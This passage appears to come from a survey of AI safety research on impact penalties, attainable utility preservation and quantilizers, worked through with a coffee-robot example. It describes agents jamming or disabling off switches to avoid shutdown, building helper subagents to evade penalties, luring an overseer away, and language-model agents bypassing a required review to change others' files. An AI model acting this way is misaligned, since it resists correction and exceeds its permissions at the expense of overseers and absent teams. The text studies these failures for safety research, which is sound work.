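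Armstrong and Levinstein also doubt that anyone could safely choose μ. Designers could start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it gradually, but the next step down might take the agent straight to dangerous behaviour. Suppose the coffee robot can't reach its off switch, a flattened plant has an impact of 1, and delivering the coffee has an impact of 0.1 by either route. The robot then goes round the plant for any μ between 0.081 and 7.29. It drives over the plant at lower values and stays at its dock at higher ones. If delivering the coffee had an impact of 10, no μ would make the robot go round the plant, and lowering μ would switch the robot directly from staying at its dock to driving over the plant.

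A low-impact agent may also be unable to do anything important. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest dividing the work between agents. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one agent calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each is penalised only for the impact it would have if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so supplying one correct coordinate would have little impact. Because both agents are actually on, the laser hits. The method fails if the agents can observe each other.

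### Three baselines

Every such penalty requires a baseline, the state with which it compares the actual state, and a measure of how far the two have diverged. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, varied these two choices separately. Their agent receives, at each step,

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, d is the measure of deviation and β is the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible acts because some tasks require them. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and with a suitable β the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs.

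The most obvious baseline is the starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. A penalty for losing such states gives the agent a reason to take the customer's food away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

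Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, much as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent may be penalised at every step while the vase is intact. To avoid this, it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2017 of this behaviour, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good result. Naiff and Goel add that reversing a change made long ago could be especially harmful, since people may have made decisions that depend on it.

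The third option, stepwise inaction, uses as its baseline the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline misses delayed effects unless the penalty accounts for predicted outcomes. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. They acknowledge that doing nothing is sometimes a poor standard. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

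### Counting what the agent can still reach

The 2017 gridworlds' side-effects environment shows why the measure of deviation matters too. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent loses a point for each step. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. A hidden safety score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) reports that A2C and Rainbow, the two programs from the off-switch test, both took irreversible actions. The researchers found this unsurprising because neither program was designed to avoid side effects.

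One simple remedy is to penalise the agent if it can't get back to the baseline. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, R(x; y) is 0 if there is no route from x to y, and otherwise γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s; s′).

This penalty fails in the box example. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. The agent can't restore the exact starting state on either route, so both routes incur the maximum penalty of 1 and the agent takes the shorter one. For the same reason, breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one.

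Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline. For each state, it asks how much harder that state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and then averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. A state that has become easier to reach contributes zero.

Suppose that the office plant now stands in a doorway and the coffee robot has to clear the way. Ignoring the robot's own position, the plant can be in the doorway, by the window, in the hall, in the kitchen beyond the hall, or flattened. The robot can slide the plant but can't lift it, and the hall is one step down from the doorway, so a plant in the hall or kitchen can't come back up. Sliding it to a neighbouring place takes one move, and so does flattening it, wherever it stands. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities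 are:

| Where the plant is | To doorway | To window | To hall | To kitchen | To flattened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Window | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Flattened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.722 |

Sliding the plant to the window makes the doorway, the hall and the kitchen slightly harder to reach, with losses of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The penalty is the average loss over all five states, which is 0.054. Flattening the plant makes the other four states permanently unreachable, and its penalty is 13 times as large. The unreachability penalty would be 0.1 for the window but 1 for both the hall and flattening, so if the window were too far away, the robot would have no reason to prefer sliding the plant to the hall over flattening it. If γ = 1, only permanent losses count,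 and the relative reachability penalties for the window, the hall and flattening become 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

With the same figures, if the robot later slides the plant from the window back to the doorway, the penalty falls to zero under the starting-state and never-acted baselines. Stepwise inaction instead adds a further penalty of 0.02, because the window is now a move away, so the robot has no incentive to undo what it has done.

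The averages also depend on how finely the designers divide the world. If they distinguished 20 places in the kitchen instead of one, the penalty for pushing the plant down into the hall would be about 0.08 instead of 0.38, though the doorway and the window would be just as unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, with the weights learned from human feedback. That would bring back some of the work of specifying values that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

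### Which combinations worked

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple Q-learning agents with each combination of baseline and measure. The bad behaviour that remained was:

| Baseline | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Pushes the box into the corner | Takes the sushi |
| Agent never acted | Pushes the box into the corner; puts the vase back if γ is below 1 | Puts the vase back if γ is below 1 |
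| Stepwise inaction | Pushes the box into the corner | None |

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline spared the sushi only because the penalty had no influence. The agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Relative reachability with γ = 1 and the never-acted baseline also passed all three tests, but it ignores any change that the agent could reverse, however long that would take.

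A fourth gridworld contained an off switch that would end the run before the agent reached its goal. With the never-acted baseline, agents with the relative reachability penalty disabled the switch. Compared with doing nothing, which would have led to shutdown, disabling the switch only added options, and the penalty counts only losses. Penalising gains as well as losses prevented this, but it also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want. Attainable utility preservation, a related penalty, penalises both. Agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues did not test their preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, on this grid because their implementation assumed a deterministic environment.

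The experiments are good evidence that these incentives exist and that the design choices affect them, but weaker evidence that a designer could get the penalty right in practice. For each gridworld, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden score, which a real-world designer would not have.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar rule from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that has flattened the plant can't obey a later order to water it. At each step, the agent therefore receives an extra reward:

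β × D × Σ F(i) V(i)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V(i) is γ raised to the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i. D is 1 at the end of the run and 1 − γ before that, as if the current task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. In the simplest version, each task is to reach one state, and all states are equally likely.

This reward alone brings back interference, because the agent can do more future tasks if it saves the sushi. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far and now starts towards the same goal. The real agent is rewarded only when both have reached it. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary agent needs n′, then V is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. In the imaginary agent's world the customer has eaten the sushi, so that agent can never reach a goal that requires it,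 and the real agent gets no reward for saving it.

Krakovna and colleagues say that an interference incentive exists when, with no task to do, some policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy of doing nothing. They prove that this cannot happen in a deterministic world, because the credit for any goal is at most γ to the power n′, which is what an agent that does nothing gets. In such a world, the rule also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

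The proof doesn't carry over easily to a world with chance events. Suppose a person walking into the room has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person is about to knock it over, and should avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90 percent of cases. It would have to compare the effects of its actions with what would have happened on that occasion without them, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do that outside a simulation.

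They also reversed their earlier advice about the baseline. In a new example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Stepwise inaction penalises the agent for opening the door, because the vase will then break if the agent does nothing more. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The never-acted baseline still contains an intact vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

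Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Krakovna and colleagues now rely on the task reward to rule out harmful offsetting. If the agent in the conveyor belt example earned its reward for every step in which the vase was intact, instead of once for lifting it off, it would have no reason to put the vase back on the belt. Designers then have to describe the task more carefully, though they still don't have to list side effects.

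In the new experiments, β was the largest value that still let the agent do its task, so choosing it required no hidden score. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state pushed the box into the corner. The future-tasks agent caused no side effects with or without the imaginary second agent, but without that second agent it took the sushi in every run. These agents calculated reachability exactly, which required more memory than the computer had in a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that estimated reachability with a neural network averaged about one side effect per run in that puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

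### Other agents' options

Relative reachability and future tasks both protect what the agent itself can do. A tall robot that puts things away on a high shelf can still reach them, but shorter people can't. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives this example and studies planners that use STRIPS, a format in which a state is a list of true facts and each action has a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Facts on neither list stay the same, which is the default that planning programs use to deal with the frame problem.

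The format makes it easy to define side effects as facts that the plan changes but the goal doesn't mention. A planner can then look for the plan with the fewest side effects. Klassen and colleagues tested this in a world where a truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

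An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and cut the animals off from all three goals. The plan with the fewest side effects changed 13 facts and still cut them off from all three. In one of the other 11 test problems, a plan that changed fewer facts blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

Klassen and colleagues therefore had the planner preserve goals instead of facts. After finding a way to the factory, the planner records the resulting state, simulates each animal trying to reach each of its goals from there, and adds a cost for every failure. The lowest-cost plan blocked only one of the three goals. In the other 11 problems, this method blocked none. The added safety takes more computing time, and planning with the truck took 38 seconds instead of half a second. *Be Considerate* (2021) also applies the idea to MDPs and compares its formulas with the future-tasks reward.

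The planner needs a list of what the others might want, which Klassen and colleagues wrote by hand. It also assumes that the others act only after the planner has finished. If the coffee robot's list included the colleague's goal of switching the robot off, a plan that permanently jammed the switch would count as blocking that goal. A plan that called her away to a meeting until the coffee arrived would not, because she could still use the switch afterwards.

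### What a learned model adds

Side effects have received little attention in symbolic planning, where one person often writes both the model and the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that this will change as planners use models learned from data. Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about what a moving robot might hit, but someone given a finished model may not know which facts it contains, or how small an object has to be for the model to label it "small". Untrained users may also expect the planner to fill gaps in a goal with common sense, as a person would.

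A learned model can also help. A more accurate model made Armstrong's box-pushing robot behave worse, but when the objective penalises side effects, a richer model lets the planner detect damage that its user never thought to mention. Klassen and colleagues therefore want researchers to train models on more of an action's effects than any one task requires. A planner can't protect a vase that its model can't represent, though, and Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider some incompleteness inevitable in any model, whether hand-written or learned.

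## Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve: attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability compares how easily an agent can get from each state to every other. In a world with a million states, that means about a trillion comparisons. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) replaced the list of states with a small set of goals. They penalise the agent whenever an action makes it better or worse at achieving those goals. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), can also penalise an agent for disabling an off switch that isn't part of its objective.

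### Protecting a goal that nobody has written down

Designers usually write a reward function, see what the agent does and then correct the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something it needs to achieve the correct goal. For example, a factory robot that has wrecked the machinery can't make widgets, however good its new instructions are. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, even before anyone has specified it.

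Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, because abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every goal that needs something it could have made.

The designers supply N of these auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function, and an action ∅ that does nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at goal i. In the simplest version of AUP, the agent maximises

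R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The agent only estimates how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals and never pursues them.

Suppose that the coffee robot treats each of its two routes as a single action, and that nobody is going to switch it off. Its designers have given it three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | After driving over the plant | After going round |
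|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Keep the hall floor clean | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Collect the post | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average change | 0 | 0.433 | 0.067 |

Before the penalty, fetching coffee by the direct route, over the plant, is worth 0.81, and fetching it by the longer route is worth 0.729. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the direct route scores 0.767 and the longer route scores 0.722, so the robot flattens the plant. With a weight of 1, the scores are 0.377 and 0.662, so it goes round. The robot switches routes at a weight of about 0.22. Above about 10.9, both routes score less than doing nothing, so it stays at its dock.

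Both routes bring the robot closer to the post, and the objective penalises that gain just as it penalises a loss. This seems odd at first, because people rarely mind if an agent becomes better at something.

### An off switch that the penalty never mentions

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Agents given the relative reachability penalty disabled their off switch, because that penalty counts only losses. AUP counts the abilities an agent keeps by avoiding shutdown as a large gain under almost every auxiliary goal. It also discourages an agent from switching itself off when nobody else was going to, because the agent would lose all its abilities.

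Suppose the colleague will switch the coffee robot off unless it jams the switch now. After shutdown, all three auxiliary values are 0. Jamming keeps them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, an average change of 0.767. If the robot then goes round the plant, the coffee is worth 0.656. With a weight of 1, the whole plan scores about −0.17 after both penalties, so the robot accepts shutdown, which scores 0. With a weight of 0.5, the plan scores about 0.24, so the robot jams the switch, even though that weight is high enough to make it avoid the plant.

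The comparison must also cover enough future steps. If the robot could wait a step and still jam the switch, then doing nothing for one step barely reduces what it can achieve, and the penalty for jamming now almost disappears. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the only auxiliary goal is to keep running. Comparing single steps gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they used in their experiments. They therefore compare simulated futures several steps long, as Krakovna and colleagues did to catch delayed effects. This requires a model of the world, which a planner has but a simple trial-and-error learner lacks.

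### Five small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids, in runs of at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for a side effect. In three grids, the possible side effects were, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off switch. The other two were for testing whether the penalty created bad incentives. One was Krakovna and colleagues' test with the vase on the conveyor belt, and in the other the agent could stop a pallet on its way to a person.

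The main AUP agent was a planner that looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model. It had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which assigned random rewards to the states. The researchers also changed one part of the design at a time:

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP planner | None |
| AUP without a model | Off switch |
| AUP with a penalty on losses only | Off switch |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | Off switch, pallet |
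| AUP with a baseline in which the agent never acted | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

The agent without a model left the off switch alone only when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. In these experiments, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Reaching the goal square ended the run and reduced all of these abilities to zero, so the penalty for finishing was always exactly λ and the net reward was 1 − λ. That reward is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finished, and no single weight made it both reach the goal and leave the switch alone.

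In the crate test, about five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This supports the idea that abilities go together, since otherwise it would take a huge number of random goals to find one that protected the crate. The comparison with relative reachability is less informative, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains. The table therefore mostly supports those two choices.

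### One random goal in SafeLife

Each of these grids has only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that AUP needed more research before it could handle worlds that are this large and also change by themselves. SafeLife is a video game version of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It earns nothing for the fragile green patterns, which it can easily destroy on its way. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

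*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that nobody had chosen. In the standard set-up, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers recorded what it saw. They trained a neural network to compress each view into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain. Over the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task with the penalty in place, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

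The comparison was with agents that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

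In a further set of runs on the first task, the AUP agents earned 98 percent of the reward and caused just over half of the side effects, so the exact figures depend on the levels. A cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting value, reduced side effects more than AUP did in the second and third tasks, but agents with this penalty earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells change without the agent's help, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

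Turner and colleagues were surprised that one goal was enough, and that four or eight did worse. They suspect that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are so strongly correlated in SafeLife that one goal can stand in for many, but they could not explain why adding goals hurt. They also suspect that the penalty happened to help the agents learn their tasks, which would explain the higher rewards. The agents were tested on levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although they stayed below those of agents without a penalty. The SafeLife results are therefore good evidence that a general penalty can work outside tiny grids, but weaker evidence about how it would work in unfamiliar situations.

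### Choosing the weight and the standard of comparison

When Turner and colleagues raised the final weight in SafeLife to 0.5, the agent became more cautious. At higher weights it stopped moving. They had suggested in 2019 that designers could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent became useful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) repeat Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that lowering the weight by one step could skip the safe range. For the coffee robot, the safe range is wide. It runs from about 0.8, where the robot stops jamming the switch, to 10.9. But its designers could see that a weight of 0.5 was too low only if they knew about the switch.

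*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models, and applies the penalty to language-model agents. The weight rises after each failure and falls after safe actions, which keeps the long-run failure rate close to a chosen target. But somebody has to observe the failures, and a guarantee about the long-run rate is of little use if one failure could be catastrophic.

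Doing nothing is also a poor standard for jobs such as driving. Lindner and colleagues add that even the baseline in which the agent never acted is unsafe if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Experts could design a safer default, but that takes time and isn't always possible. The simulated futures cause a related problem because they assume the agent does nothing after the action it is considering. If that action is a jump, the simulation leaves out any preparation for landing.

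In a chaotic world, almost any action leads to a future that differs greatly from the one in which the agent did nothing. Even moving around a room eventually changes the weather. If the penalty is the same for ordinary weather as for a hurricane the agent has caused, any weight high enough to prevent the hurricane also stops the agent from moving. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as agents learn to predict the effects of their actions in more detail.

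### Which changes matter, and to whom

The size of a side effect is a poor measure of its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen. The agent chooses the toxic reaction because it releases less waste. Raising the penalty's weight eventually makes the agent close the plant, but no weight makes it prefer the harmless reaction.

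AUP could avoid this if some of its auxiliary goals required clean air or water. But the designers would then have to work out which goals represent what people value, and using random goals was meant to make that unnecessary.

A general penalty can also block large changes that people would welcome. If the plant's agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage it from using that method. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could treat a large penalty as a reason to ask its designers, instead of subtracting it. Good plans that the designers hadn't expected could then go ahead, provided the designers could judge them.

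The abilities in the formula are also the agent's own, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes. If the coffee robot locks the colleague out of her office but keeps the key, its own abilities hardly change, so the penalty is almost zero. The considerate planners described earlier avoid this by simulating what others want to do, but they need a list of those wants.

### A helper that acts while the agent does nothing

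An agent might also leave the work to something whose abilities the penalty doesn't measure. Armstrong's 2020 online essay *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot agent that earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The agent's one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. It can build a second robot from three parts that lie nearby.

Suppose that the penalty compares each action with a single step of doing nothing. The robot then proceeds as follows:

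1. It assembles the helper without legs. Throughout, its own quickest way to the red button is to walk there, so its measured ability stays the same.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the blue button by any means.
3. It attaches the legs. The helper's two idle turns mean that it can't affect the robot's walk to the red button, so there is still no penalty.
4. It does nothing from then on. Its action is now identical to the one the formula compares it with, so the penalty is always zero, whatever the helper does.

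Simulating further ahead makes this harder. If both simulated futures have the robot doing nothing after the current step, the helper can't distinguish them from what really happens, so it never becomes completely free, though it still has more freedom than the robot would. A penalty that stops the robot from gaining the ability to reach the red button doesn't stop an independent helper from passing right next to the button, because the robot couldn't make the helper turn.

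Naiff and Goel summarise the general result that a robot can use a helper to avoid a penalty for gaining abilities, but not a penalty for losing them. AUP penalises both, so to avoid its penalty the robot has to satisfy several conditions at once, and each auxiliary goal adds more. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could do this, since it only has to reduce the penalty.

The weakness is in the half of the penalty that protects the off switch. An agent could let people switch it off but leave behind a helper that carries on with the task. Soares and colleagues' requirement about successors was meant to prevent this.

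The penalty could include the helper's abilities, but then somebody has to define a helper. Armstrong points out that the robot could use a rolling boulder instead, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. The robot could also do without a helper by restricting itself. If it made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without gaining the ability to reach it.

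### Does a penalty leave the unwanted incentive in place?

The helper illustrates a general objection from Soares and colleagues, that a penalty sends the search towards harm its wording does not cover. In their example, an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to convince its programmers that the goal is right, and a penalty for deception does not remove that reason. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. A better design would never give the agent a reason to mislead anyone.

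Defenders of AUP can reply that it doesn't name any particular harm, so the agent has no list to work around. When the coffee robot had a fixed penalty for jamming its switch, it sent the colleague a message calling her away instead. AUP rules out that alternative if its penalty is weighted heavily enough. Jamming the switch, hiding and sending the message all keep the robot running when it would otherwise be off. All three therefore greatly increase its abilities compared with doing nothing, and AUP penalises them without the designers having to think of them beforehand.

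This answers the complaint about wording well, but the toaster comparison still applies. The task reward still favours staying on, and the penalty has to outweigh it, which it failed to do at a weight of 0.5. Nayebi's 2025 design, which includes a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs, ranks safety above the task instead of weighing the two against each other. A general measure also needs definitions of its own, such as what counts as doing nothing and where the agent ends and its helper begins. There are fewer of these than there are possible harms, but a gap in one can let through almost any harm. The reply is therefore least convincing for agents that can find such gaps, which are the agents Soares and colleagues were worried about.

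### A named penalty on favours between language-model agents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein tested a penalty that does specify a harm in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (October 2026). Two copies of a language model worked on separate programming tasks in the same collection of files. One, the requester, needed a change to a file that belonged to the other, the owner. The rules required such changes to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer had stopped responding. The owner often made the change anyway, which its file permissions allowed, although nobody had told it to help and it gained nothing. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour.

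They tested the penalty on risky tasks, in which the most obvious change would break the software of a third team that had no agent present. A safe alternative always existed. Normally, each agent earned 10 points for every test that its own work passed. The penalty was an instruction saying that both agents would also lose 10 points for every test of the absent teams that failed, together with a running record of the points lost. Two other groups of agents had no penalty but received reports of the broken tests before the next task. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and each group did 20 runs of ten tasks:

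| Condition | Tasks in which the owner did a favour | Favours that harmed an absent team |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Report of the failures | 82.5% | 25.5% |
| Report that also identified the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% |

With 200 tasks per group, the penalty reduced harmful favours from 68 to 34, while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. In one task, the owner without a penalty raised a size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every team. With the penalty, it added a separate limit for the requester and left the shared one unchanged. The penalty also prevented some harmless help. In another task, the owner without a penalty safely extended how long one service kept its logs, but with the penalty it only endorsed the proposal and left the file unchanged.

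The reports reduced harm about as much as the penalty did, and the owners did more favours than before. The agents also learned from the penalty record that something had broken, so part of the penalty's effect may have come from that information and not from the lost points. The experiment also differs from AUP because its penalty specified which tests to protect and was an instruction in a prompt, which a language model may or may not treat as its objective.

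Even with the penalty, the owners bypassed the review procedure in 70.5 percent of tasks, because the penalty covered broken tests but not skipped reviews. In separate runs, Choudhury and colleagues told the agents to make only the changes their own task needed. The favours stopped completely, and the requesters completed none of their tasks.

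## Limiting the search: quantilizers

An impact penalty changes the objective, but the planner still carries out whichever plan scores highest. Jessica Taylor proposed keeping the imperfect objective and changing how the planner chooses. *New paper* (2015), from her employer at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes her quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring plans among those that people would ordinarily use. An agent told to reduce cancer rates might find that spreading some other terminal illness scores well. Hardly anyone would try that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

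### Picking from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs an ordinary distribution D, which gives each plan the probability that, say, a person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by the objective and keeps the top plans that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, notes that this rule ranges from imitation to optimisation. At q = 1 the agent behaves like the people it copies, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring plan that any of them might choose.

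Suppose that office staff have been steering the coffee robot by remote control, and that their drives supply the ordinary distribution:

| Plan | Score | Staff | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam the switch, drive straight | 0.729 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Jam the switch, go round | 0.656 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Drive straight | 0.648 | 1% | 10% | 98% |
| Go round | 0.583 | 60% | 89.8% | 0 |
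| Go round, stopping once | 0.525 | 38.98% | 0 | 0 |

A maximiser always jams the switch. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 usually goes round the plant and leaves the switch alone, although neither is part of the objective. With q = 0.01 it still rarely touches the switch, but it heads for the plant 99 percent of the time. At q = 0.0001 it does exactly what the maximiser does.

### The cost bound

The guarantee follows from the fact that the quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let Q(a) be the probability that it picks plan a, and let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Then

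Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of a plan drawn from the ordinary distribution. The designers don't have to know which plans are harmful, or why. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1 percent. At q = 0.0001 the limit is one in a hundred, and at q = 0.000001 it is 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

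Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind. In the worst case, the hidden harm comes from the plan whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to D. If the designers accept a factor of 1/q for that plan, they may as well allow the same factor for all the best-scoring plans, which gives a quantilizer.

As Carey restates the result, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, where k is the expected hidden loss from an ordinary plan. If one ordinary plan in a million causes a disaster that loses a million points, k is 1. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 then raises the possible loss from 10 points to 100, so the guarantee improves only if the expected score rises by more than 90 points. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor adds that if no value of q guarantees a positive result, the agent should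 do nothing.

The bound can fail if plans have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 1,000 points of hidden harm and the other half do 1,000 points of hidden good. The average net harm is zero, but if the objective ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks a harmful plan every time. Carey corrects the guarantee by subtracting c(1 − q)/q, where c is the largest possible hidden benefit. In this example the correction is 1,000 points, which equals the loss. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

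### Disasters made of ordinary steps

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that risk accumulates. A risk of one in ten thousand per choice can reach 63 percent over ten thousand independent choices, while people making the same number of choices, each with a risk of one in a million, would face a total risk of about 1 percent.

The bound gives less protection against harm that takes several steps. Suppose that a disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and that people make each of them one time in a hundred. A person would cause the disaster one time in a million. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.01, and each of the three choices has the highest score at its stage, the agent makes all three and the disaster is certain. The bound holds at every step, since each choice is only 100 times as likely as it would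 be for a person, but over three steps these factors multiply to a million.

Quantilizing once over whole plans restores the limit of one in ten thousand. But the designers then need an ordinary distribution over whole plans, and most long plans have few precedents.

### Where ordinary plans come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably fine, but searching hard by the wrong standard could turn up only bad apples. It then raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

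An obvious source for the base distribution is a generative model trained on human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, suggests asking a language model how a good person would carry out the task, sampling many answers and keeping the best. The model might instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good. With more samples and a smaller q, the selected answer could also come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant biologist.

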